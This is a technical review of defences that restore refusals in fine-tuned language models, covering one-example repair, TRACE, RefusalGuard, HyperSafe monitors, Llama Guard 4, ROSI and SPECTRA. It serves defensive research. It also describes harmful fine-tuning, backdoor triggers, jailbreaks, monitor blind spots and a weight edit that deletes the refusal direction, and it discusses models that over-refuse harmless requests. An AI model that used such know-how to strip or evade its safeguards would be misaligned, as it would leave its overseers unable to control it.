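In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the gradients of 100 safety examples and 100 science questions and measured how far each set pointed in a common direction. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the total across the top 64 for safety, compared with 27% for science. This supports the idea that safety training relies on unusually few directions. However, refusals also resemble each other more than answers to science questions do, which may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues also found that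 a few safety examples could restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning. Even a fixed refusal-style prefix cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem about how quickly the repair converges. It concerns the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is high while the desired answer is improbable, and its lowest possible value $\mathcal{L}^*$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

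- Near each step, a matrix $H$ bounds the curvature of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is at most $\ell$, and its *effective rank*, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most $r$.
- The loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 \geq \mu(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*)$, so the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is still above its minimum.
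- The step size $\eta$ is at most $1/(\ell r)$.

Each step then shrinks the remaining gap by a fixed proportion:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}^* \leq (1-\mu\eta)\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}^*).$$

If $\mu\eta$ were 0.5, for example, ten steps would reduce the gap to less than a thousandth of its original size. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum takes on the order of

$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}$$

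steps, where $\theta_0$ now means the weights at the start of the repair. The number of parameters does not appear in this formula, although $r$, $\ell$ and $\mu$ could themselves change with model size.

The theorem doesn't explain why one example is enough. It shows that under these assumptions the model learns the answer it is training on, but not that the model will refuse different harmful requests, answer harmless ones or keep its task skills. The low-rank assumption is also unnecessary for convergence at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Standard theory for gradient descent gives such a rate using only the limit $\ell$ and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and its bound on the number of steps is smaller by a factor of $r$.

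In experiments, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters were trained on 100 harmful examples, and all recovered their safety within ten passes. The number of updates did not grow with model size, although each update takes more compute in a larger model.

### Comparison with other defences

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with seven others. *Vaccine* trains the aligned base model, before customisation, to stay safe while its internal representations are artificially disturbed. *Lisa* adds safety data during customisation, and *BackdoorAlign* uses safety examples that begin with a hidden trigger. *ConstrainedSFT* limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer. *STAR-DSS* uses a safety signal for each token to adjust what the model learns from each part of an answer.

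The other two work on the finished model. *Antidote* removes parameters it identifies as harmful, and *DirectionAlign* resets some of the weights to their values in the aligned base model.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on SQL Create, a harmless dataset for writing database queries. Attack success is the share of HEx-PHI requests whose answers the HarmBench classifier labelled harmful. The SQL score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference query, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPU hours exclude ordinary fine-tuning.

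| Method | Attack success | SQL score | MMLU | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.78 | – |
| Vaccine | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.10 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.58 | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.13 | 0.04 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.19 | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.26 | 0.25 |
| DirectionAlign | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.94 | 1.33 |
| STAR-DSS | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.70 | 2.45 |
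| One example | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.76 | 0.02 |

Only STAR-DSS was as safe as the one-example repair, and it took over 100 times as long. Antidote was almost as fast as the repair, but it left about two-thirds of the harmful answers and lost nearly seven points on the SQL task. The repair also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where it reduced attack success from 12.4% to 0%, but it used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer.

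The 0.02 hours are about 72 seconds, which is roughly a tenth of the 779 seconds that SFT took in the SafetyLock paper and less than the 2 to 10 minutes that SafetyLock needs to extract its directions. The comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ, but safety training may well be the faster repair for a provider with a single fine-tuned version. The 72 seconds probably exclude the search for the example, which a provider can skip by using the published one. Using fewer examples saves time but not necessarily memory, because the GPU still has to hold a gradient for every trained weight.

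### Partial recovery and possible side effects

Recovery was less complete in other models. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI for three aligned base models and for their fine-tuned versions before and after the one-example repair.

| Model | Aligned base model | 100 harmful examples | SQL Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% → 0.0% | 18.5% → 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 34.5% → 17.0% |
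| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% → 10.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |

The repaired Mistral model still gave harmful answers to about one request in six, and Qwen to about one in ten. These rates are below those of the aligned base models, so the repair reversed the damage from fine-tuning. A provider that needs lower rates would have to do more.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the repair fail. In one test, the harmful training data included the same question about security checks, but with a harmful answer. In another, the model was trained to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. In both tests, the repair still reduced the attack success rate to 0% for Llama, 15–19% for Mistral and 9–11% for Qwen. Raising the number of harmful examples to 1,000 made almost no difference. The repair lowered scores on the harmless tasks by at most 0.3 points.

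Repaired models that are safer than the aligned originals may have become too cautious. The paper doesn't test this with XSTest, OR-Bench or any similar set of requests. Its appendix mentions false refusal only for the direct weight edit, whose strength can be adjusted. At strengths below about 0.8, many harmful answers remained. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task score fell quickly. The range that worked well was narrow, from 1.0 to 1.2, and the paper does not establish whether the ten rounds of training change the model by an amount equivalent to a strength in that range.

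When Zhang and colleagues added more safety examples, they barely reduced attack success, and task performance fell noticeably. The training method also matters. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that DPO restored the most safety in most of its comparisons but made the models less useful.

### Reruns by other teams

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared one-example training with their own repair. They used almost the same refusal about security checks, but different harmful data, test questions and judges. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a guard model classified as safe, before and after the repair.

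| Harmful training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 18% → 100% | 3% → 36% |
| 500 examples | 10% → 67% | 5% → 53% |
| 1,000 examples | 11% → 13% | 2% → 2% |

These results contradict the claim that one example works however much harmful data the model has seen. After 1,000 harmful examples, the repair had almost no effect on either model, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, only 7% to 47% of answers were safe after the repair. Longer fine-tuning made the repair less effective in at least one setting. When the first Qwen model in the table trained for 30 passes instead of 5, its safety after the repair fell from 36% to 23%.

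The three harmful datasets differ in content as well as size, so the number of examples may not be the cause. Researchers who promote a rival method also have little incentive to make this one perform as well as it can. But their version worked perfectly for Llama in one setting, so a simple coding mistake is an unlikely explanation.

The rerun confirmed that the repair is fast, taking about 15 seconds per model on a machine with eight GPUs. The repair also kept accuracy to within a point in five of six tests with harmless fine-tuning. In the sixth, Llama's accuracy on SQL queries fell from 81% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues had found no loss on this task, but they counted shared words, and a query can contain the right words and still be wrong. The rerun compared the structure of the queries instead. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) also reran the repair in *HyperSafe* and found few harmful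 answers but large accuracy losses on several tasks.

TRACE is a form of safety training that a provider does once for each aligned base model. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful and ordinary data to imitate what customers might do. After each update to this copy, it also updates a separate LoRA patch to restore refusals and preserve ordinary answers. The provider can then add the finished patch to any fine-tuned version of that base model. Training the patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it took 0.41 seconds.

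With the patch, at least 94% of answers were safe in all 12 harmful and mixed settings, and task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's. Training on simulated damage was essential, as a patch trained only on the intact base model left just 16% of answers safe. Li, He and colleagues leave false refusals on borderline requests to future work, and no other team has yet confirmed their results. Still, TRACE shows that the work of safety training can also be shared across many customised models, which was supposed to be SafetyLock's main advantage.

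### Protecting refusals during customisation

Another option is to prevent the damage while the model learns its new task. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first extract several refusal directions from the aligned base model. They then freeze its weights and train small modules that edit its activations. The training loss includes a penalty for any part of an edit that lies along the refusal directions:

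$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|P_l(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_l-\mathbf{h}_l)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_l$ is the activation at layer $l$ before the edit and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_l$ is the activation after it. $P_l$ keeps only the part of the difference along the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). An edit of (4, −3) is at right angles to it and incurs no penalty. An edit of (3, 4) has the same length but lies entirely along the refusal direction, so its penalty is $25\lambda$.

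RefusalGuard combines both approaches because it trains an activation intervention, which remains active whenever the model runs.

Asif and Amiri first trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. With ordinary LoRA, attack success on three sets of harmful requests then ranged from 69% to 75%. With RefusalGuard it was between 0.9% and 2.0%, but accuracy on three general tests was 6.5 to 9 points lower than with LoRA. The cost was smaller when the training data were harmless:

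| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 35–40% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% → 80.4% |

Most of the reduction in attack success seems to come from the penalty itself. In a separate test, attack success was 41% with the same modules but no penalty. A moderate penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) reduced this to 12% and lowered task performance by about one point. The strongest penalty reduced it to 7%, the same rate as the aligned base model, and lowered task performance by about three points.

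The paper's harmfulness ratings are hard to reconcile with these results. After harmful fine-tuning with RefusalGuard, Llama refused 99% of AdvBench requests, yet 21% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. If both figures were right, at least a fifth of the answers would be refusals that were also rated extremely harmful. Either the ratings or the refusal counts are probably wrong, so the very low attack success rates need independent confirmation. The study also doesn't measure false refusals.

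Only someone who controls the fine-tuning run, such as a company that customises models on its own servers, can use RefusalGuard. The owner of an already fine-tuned model would have to repeat the customisation from the aligned base model, using the original training data.

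## HyperSafe, which generates a safety monitor for each fine-tuned model

HyperSafe works on models that a customer has already fine-tuned, and it changes neither their weights nor their activations. Aliev and colleagues attach a small network that reads the fine-tuned model's activations as it processes a prompt and estimates how likely the prompt is to be harmful. If the estimate is high, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

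SafetyLock steers every request with the same vector, so its answers to harmless questions may change slightly too. With HyperSafe, a harmless prompt gets either its usual answer or a refusal. However, HyperSafe doesn't repair the fine-tuned model, so any harmful prompt that the monitor misses reaches a model with weakened refusals. The monitor also depends on fine-tuned models still representing harmful and harmless prompts differently, and Cao and colleagues found good evidence that they do.

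### From fingerprint to refusal

The first step is to run the fine-tuned model on 50 *calibration prompts*, which are ordinary prompts from the customer's own task. At each layer $l$, the software records the activation $\mathbf{h}_l$ at the last token of every prompt and takes the average:

$$\mathbf{a}_l = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbf{h}_l(x_i).$$

For Llama-3-8B, this gives 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which together form the model's *fingerprint*. The software splits each vector into a direction and the logarithm of its length. For instance, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the number 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. This separates the kind of change fine-tuning caused from the strength of that change.

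A *hypernetwork*, meaning a network whose output is the weights of another network, then turns the fingerprint into a monitor. It has about 230 million parameters and generates the monitor one layer at a time. The weights of layer $k$ are

$$\theta_k = H_k(\mathbf{a}_{\phi(k)}, \mathbf{z}),$$

where $\phi(k)$ is the layer of the main model that the monitor's layer $k$ reads, and $\mathbf{z}$ is a summary of the whole fingerprint.

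The monitor, or *side network*, is a transformer with 12 layers, each a quarter as wide as the main model's. It adds 3–4% to the number of parameters. The input to each of its layers is a mixture:

$$\mathbf{s}_k^{\text{in}} = \mu_k W\,\mathbf{h}_{\phi(k)} + (1-\mu_k)\,\mathbf{s}_{k-1}.$$

Here $W$ shrinks the main model's activation to the side network's width, and $\mathbf{s}_{k-1}$ is the output of the previous side layer. The gate $\mu_k$, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the mixture that comes from the main model. A small classifier converts the last side layer's output, averaged over all tokens, into a score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal.

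The side network has to process every prompt to score it, so the paper's claim that harmless prompts bypass it entirely can only be true of the answering stage. The extra work per request is therefore small and does not grow with the length of the answer, although Aliev and colleagues do not report any measurements of the delay.

A monitor that scores only the prompt also can't catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked harmless. Other monitors keep reading activations while the model writes its answer. In *PGuard* (2026), a team at Alibaba tested one such monitor. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length.

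### The preparation behind a single forward pass

Aliev and colleagues give the setup cost for each fine-tuned version as one forward pass, meaning one run of the hypernetwork without any training. Generating a monitor takes less than a minute on one GPU. Before that, however, the provider has to prepare the hypernetwork, once for each aligned base model:

1. Fine-tune the base model separately on 18 datasets, which produces 18 practice models.
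2. Train a side network for each practice model, using about 7,000 harmful prompts from the public BeaverTails collection and harmless prompts from that model's own task.
3. Train the hypernetwork to predict the 18 side networks from the practice models' fingerprints.

The third step minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}.$$

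The first term is the squared difference between the generated weights and the trained ones. The other two penalise wrong verdicts on prompts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$ uses prompts that did not contribute to the fingerprint. When Aliev and colleagues removed the harmless prompts from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9% because the monitors blocked too many ordinary requests. The harmful rate also fell slightly, from 0.1% to 0.0%, so a comparison based only on safety would have favoured the worse monitors.

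The paper doesn't report the total compute for this preparation, but its structure suggests a break-even point of roughly 18 fine-tuned versions. A provider with fewer versions could skip the hypernetwork and train a side network directly for each one, which would require fewer side networks and no practice models.

The practice models also need to cover general instructions. Leaving out the six datasets of this kind raised the harmful rate on unfamiliar models from 0.05% to 4.88%, while leaving out mathematics and code made almost no difference.

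Aliev and colleagues did not test whether each version needs its own monitor. They could have done so by comparing the generated monitors with a single side network, trained once and attached to every version. Two of their results suggest that a shared monitor might do quite well. Monitors generated for LoRA versions also worked on versions whose full weights had been trained on the same data, cutting the average harmful rate from 14.6% to 0.1%. When the calibration prompts no longer came from the customer's task, average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points and the harmful rate rose from 0.1% to just 0.3%. If a shared monitor came close to these results, most of the preparation would be unnecessary.

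### Results on unfamiliar fine-tuned versions

The experiments used Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, both from 2024, and 22 harmless datasets that ranged from science questions to everyday instructions. In each of three rounds, Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 18 datasets and held back the other four for testing. This gave 12 test versions of each base model, all fine-tuned on data absent from the hypernetwork's training.

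The table shows averages over these 12 versions. The harmful rate is the share of harmful requests whose answers a moderation model classified as harmful. The column for one-example training shows results from Aliev and colleagues' rerun of that method.

| Model | Measure | Aligned base model | Fine-tuned | One-example training | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Task accuracy | 47.7% | 69.3% | 54.0% | 68.5% |
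| | Harmful rate, BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| | Harmful rate, AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| | Harmful rate, HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Task accuracy | 53.4% | 73.0% | 66.6% | 72.8% |
| | Harmful rate, BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| | Harmful rate, AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| | Harmful rate, HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 6.6% | 0.1% |

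HyperSafe cut average harmful rates from 19–31% to almost zero, and no version exceeded 0.7% on any test. The BeaverTails test prompts are separate from the training prompts but come from the same collection. AdvBench and HEx-PHI were not used in training, so results on them are better evidence that the monitors recognise unfamiliar harmful requests.

Two versions account for almost all of the small average loss of accuracy on Llama. Accuracy on AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, and the score on Dolly's everyday instructions fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. The other ten versions lost at most 0.4 points, and no Qwen version lost more than 0.5.

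Because HyperSafe never alters an answer, these losses must come mainly from harmless prompts that it refused. If a refusal scores zero and the blocked prompts were typical, the monitor blocked about 4% of the news articles and 9% of the Dolly prompts. Articles about wars and crimes could easily have triggered the monitor. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 0.3 points. Blocking prompts cannot raise accuracy, so differences of a few tenths are probably noise.

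Figures for individual models also need some caution. After LoRA fine-tuning on ARC, a set of science questions, Llama has a harmful rate of 41.7% in the paper's main results but 8.6% in its comparison with full fine-tuning. The two rates may come from separate training runs, which can differ a lot in safety.

The tests of HyperSafe also leave out the hardest conditions. All the fine-tuning data were harmless, and none of the three sets of harmful requests consists of jailbreaks. SafetyLock's reported results are weaker, but they include models that Zhu and colleagues had deliberately trained to be harmful.

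### Why one-example training did so much worse here

Zhang and colleagues had found that training on one refusal cost at most 0.3 points on harmless tasks. In the rerun, average accuracy fell by 15.3 points on Llama and 6.4 on Qwen. The damage was very uneven. Of the 24 fine-tuned models, 15 lost less than three points or even improved slightly, and two lost about five. The other seven account for most of the loss:

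| Model | Fine-tuning task | Task accuracy | Harmful rate, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ARC (science questions) | 86.6% → 18.8% | 41.7% → 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenHermes (instructions) | 54.9% → 16.4% | 41.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca (instructions) | 39.0% → 15.2% | 23.0% → 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Dolly (instructions) | 37.8% → 16.9% | 38.6% → 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Open (factual questions) | 77.4% → 55.9% | 20.1% → 2.7% |
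| Qwen2-7B | HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 93.2% → 58.0% | 32.9% → 4.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | NQ-Open (factual questions) | 54.8% → 23.7% | 11.9% → 11.9% |

The first four rows look like the results of a model that refuses almost everything. Harmful answers practically disappeared, and the ARC score fell below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the model may often not have chosen an option at all. Training on too few refusals can cause this. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), models trained towards refusals came to refuse indiscriminately, whether the training used one refusal text or 154 different ones. Models trained towards 1,000 different ordinary answers did not, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the variety of the texts or their content made the difference.

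In the last row, Qwen lost more than half its accuracy on NQ-Open but gave exactly as many harmful answers on BeaverTails as before, so blanket refusal cannot explain the drop. The model may have lost some of what it had learned about the task, or begun to answer in full sentences when the scoring was designed for answers of a few words.

The two studies also differ in several ways that could have affected the outcome:

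- **Models.** Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and the rerun used Llama-3 and Qwen2.
- **Tasks.** The original tests covered database queries, school mathematics and summaries of conversations. None of these is among the 12 tasks in the rerun, and two of the three original scores only count shared words.
- **Training settings.** The original method trains on the example ten times with a learning rate of 0.00002. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Aliev and colleagues don't report which rate or which refusal they used in the rerun. They trained their own task models and side networks with a rate of 0.0002, and using this for the repair as well would have made every step about ten times as large.

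The third difference could explain a lot, because Zhang and colleagues themselves found that too strong a correction makes a model refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that the settings matter. General ability barely changed when they used 50 safety examples, five passes and a learning rate of 0.00001 (half that of the original one-example method) to repair models fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

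Aliev and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method. So were Li and colleagues, who developed the TRACE patch, but they found a different problem. In their rerun, accuracy mostly held up after harmless fine-tuning, while safety often failed to recover after harmful fine-tuning. The two reruns used different kinds of fine-tuning data, so both results could be right.

One-example training is therefore less dependable than the original results suggested, but the rerun doesn't show that it has to damage a model. A provider could catch most of the failures in the table by testing the repaired model on its own task, and could then repeat the repair with a lower learning rate in only a minute or two.

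### Harmless prompts that merely sound harmful

Aliev and colleagues measured each model's accuracy only on the task it had been fine-tuned for. A monitor for a model trained on yes-or-no questions could therefore refuse every other kind of request without lowering the measured accuracy. They did not test HyperSafe on XSTest, OR-Bench or any similar set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

This concern is realistic because each side network is trained on harmless prompts from one task and harmful prompts from BeaverTails, so it could partly learn to tell familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. This is less likely for versions trained on broad collections of instructions, but even the harmless prompts in those collections seldom sound dangerous.

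Measurements of other monitors show that testing on ordinary prompts reveals little about this problem. *PGuard* reports the share of harmless prompts that each of several monitors flagged. The first four rows cover monitors that read the protected model's activations, and the last two cover separate guard models.

| Monitor | Alpaca | Average of XSTest and OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 0.16% | 17.38% |
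| SIREN | 3.59% | 22.41% |
| PGuard, most cautious version | 0.56% | 16.09% |
| PGuard, least cautious version | 0.24% | 6.12% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.43% | 10.29% |
| WildGuard | 0.62% | 4.86% |

NExT-Guard flagged about one Alpaca prompt in 600 but more than one in six of the prompts that sound dangerous. HyperSafe was not part of this comparison. Adding it barely changed the score on Alpaca, which was 38.9% with the monitor and 39.0% without, but this does not show whether HyperSafe would behave more like NExT-Guard or the least cautious version of PGuard.

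### Comparison with Llama Guard 4

A provider could also put a general-purpose guard model in front of all its fine-tuned versions. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* is a classifier with 12 billion parameters that can check prompts, answers or both. It needs no preparation for a new fine-tuned version, and fine-tuning cannot weaken it. But it is larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama it would protect here, and it has to process every text in full. HyperSafe's side network adds only 3–4% because the main model has already done most of the computation needed to interpret the prompt.

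Aliev and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Llama Guard 4 | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | 53.6% | 0.1% |

The two columns don't seem to measure the same thing, although the paper labels both as harmful rates. The unprotected fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful answers to at most 41.7% of the BeaverTails prompts. A filter cannot raise that share to 53.6%, so the figures for Llama Guard 4 must count harmful prompts that it failed to flag. HyperSafe's figures count harmful answers, which are also rarer because the fine-tuned models still refuse many requests themselves.

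A rough correction is to assume that the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to the prompts Llama Guard 4 missed as often as they did to the rest. About 1.5% of AdvBench and HEx-PHI prompts and 12% of BeaverTails prompts would then have led to harmful answers. HyperSafe would still be ahead, but by a much smaller margin.

Another reason the BeaverTails result favours HyperSafe is that its side networks were trained on the same collection. Llama Guard 4 follows Meta's own list of 14 hazard categories, and some prompts that count as harmful in BeaverTails may fall outside it. Meta leaves other companies' guards out of its tests because of such differences in policy.

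The comparison also omits the false-alarm rate, without which a low miss rate means little. In Meta's tests on English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, so beating it isn't a very demanding test. Other separate guard models do better against monitors that read activations. In *PGuard*, five of them averaged 0.81–0.83 on prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Three earlier methods that use the protected model's internal signals scored 0.74–0.79, and the paper's new monitors scored 0.82–0.84.

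The same study supports the claim that reading activations is cheaper than running a separate guard model. Serving a large guard model raised total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the unprotected model, while one of the new monitors added only 3.6%. These monitors are built differently from HyperSafe's side network, so HyperSafe's overhead could be higher or lower.

A provider can also combine the two kinds of guard by having a separate model check only the answers that the activation reader flags. In a test on Alpaca, the activation reader flagged 0.215% of answers, and the separate model reduced this to 0.056%. The separate model corrects false alarms, but it never receives the harmful answers that the activation reader missed.

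## SPECTRA and ROSI, which write a refusal direction into the weights

HyperSafe runs an extra network beside the model, and the online version of SafetyLock needs software that changes activations during generation. A provider can avoid both by measuring a refusal direction in the activations and writing it into the weights. The result is an ordinary model file that any serving program can run at the usual speed. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a weight edit can delete the refusal direction, and ROSI and SPECTRA use weight edits to strengthen it.

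### ROSI, a rank-one change in every layer

In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues introduced Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). They extract a refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ of length 1 from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They then edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Each layer has two of these, the output matrix of the attention module and that of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the module that processes each token separately. The edit is

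$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{s}}\,\bar{\mathbf{w}}^{\top},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average of the rows of $W$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added matrix has rank one, which means that everything it contributes to the output lies along a single direction. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, it contributes $\alpha(\bar{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{s}}$.

The formula doesn't guarantee the small, consistent push towards refusal that the paper describes. Since $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, $\bar{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is the average entry of the original output $W\mathbf{x}$. If the output is (3, 1), ROSI adds $2\alpha\hat{\mathbf{s}}$. If it is (−3, 1), ROSI subtracts $\alpha\hat{\mathbf{s}}$, which pushes away from refusal. The formula also doesn't tie the size of the push to how harmful the request is, so the case for ROSI depends on its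 test results.

Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI to nine aligned models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows five of them before and after the edit. WildJailbreak is a set of harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |
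| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |

False refusals increased most in the two smallest models. Most scores on general tests changed by less than a point. The largest drop, 4.4 points on yes-or-no questions, was again in the smallest Qwen model.

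All nine were aligned models as their developers released them, so these results concern strengthening safety rather than repairing it. The closest test of repair used four Dolphin models, which their developer had fine-tuned to comply with almost anything. These models have little refusal behaviour to measure, so Abu Shairah and colleagues added a system prompt telling them to decline harmful requests, extracted the direction with the prompt in place, and then removed the prompt. Refusals rose from 50.0% to 86.0% in the 3-billion-parameter Dolphin and from 65.8% to 100% in the 8-billion one. When the direction was extracted without the system prompt, ROSI made three of the four models less safe.

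Even the Dolphin model that refused every plain harmful request remained easy to jailbreak. DAN, a well-known family of role-play prompts, succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3% before the edit.

### How SPECTRA builds its edit

ROSI takes its refusal direction from the model it edits, which is a problem when fine-tuning has damaged that model's refusals. Chhabra and colleagues' SPECTRA (Spectral Refusal Alignment) instead takes the direction from the aligned base model. It also tries to limit the edit to the part of the weight matrix that is most active on harmful requests.

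The first step is to find that part. The software runs the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and records the inputs to an output matrix $W$ at each token of the response. These inputs form the columns of a matrix $X$. The software then computes the singular value decomposition of the outputs $WX$:

$$WX = USV^{\top}.$$

It keeps the $\rho$ strongest output directions, which are the first $\rho$ columns of $U$, and builds the projection $P = U_\rho U_\rho^{\top}$ from them. Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps only the part that lies in the span of those directions. Among all matrices of rank $\rho$ or less, $PW$ reproduces the outputs on these harmful texts most closely.

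The second step adds the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ of the aligned base model:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}PW.$$

SPECTRA makes this change in a single layer, to the attention output matrix and, in the Llama models, also the MLP output matrix. Every term on the right-hand side is known, so the edit takes one matrix calculation, with no gradients or training loop.

### Why the edit amounts to steering that depends on the input

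Let $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}$ be the output before the edit. Then

$$W'\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}PW\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{h} + \beta\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad \beta = \alpha\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}P\mathbf{h}.$$

The edited matrix therefore produces the old output plus a multiple of the refusal direction, as if software had added a steering vector at that point. The multiple $\beta$ depends on the input and is large when the old output has a large component along $\mathbf{r}$ within the subspace that harmful texts use most.

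Take $\mathbf{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and suppose that $P$ keeps only the first coordinate.

| | Harmful input | Harmless input |
|---|---|---|
| Output $\mathbf{h}$ before the edit | (5, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Part kept by $P$ | (5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Strength $\beta$ | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Output after the edit | (5.9, 2.2) | (0.59, 2.12) |

The push is ten times as strong for the harmful input as for the harmless one. Without the projection, it would be only twice as strong (1.9 versus 0.95).

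This equivalence is exact because $W$ is the last linear step before the residual stream. It is only approximate for edits deeper inside a module. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to an MLP's weights match small shifts in its activations to first order if the shift comes after the MLP, but that a shift before it cannot reproduce changes to the output matrix.

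A fixed steering vector pushes every input equally and, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) also points out, amounts to a bias edit like SafetyLock's. For edits to a weight matrix, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, give a useful general form:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\mathbf{u}\mathbf{k}^{\top}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction of the push, and $\mathbf{k}$ determines which inputs trigger it. ROSI uses the average row for $\mathbf{k}$, and SPECTRA uses $W^{\top}P\mathbf{r}$. Steer2Edit, which edits selected attention heads and MLP neurons, uses $W^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, which is SPECTRA's vector without the projection $P$.

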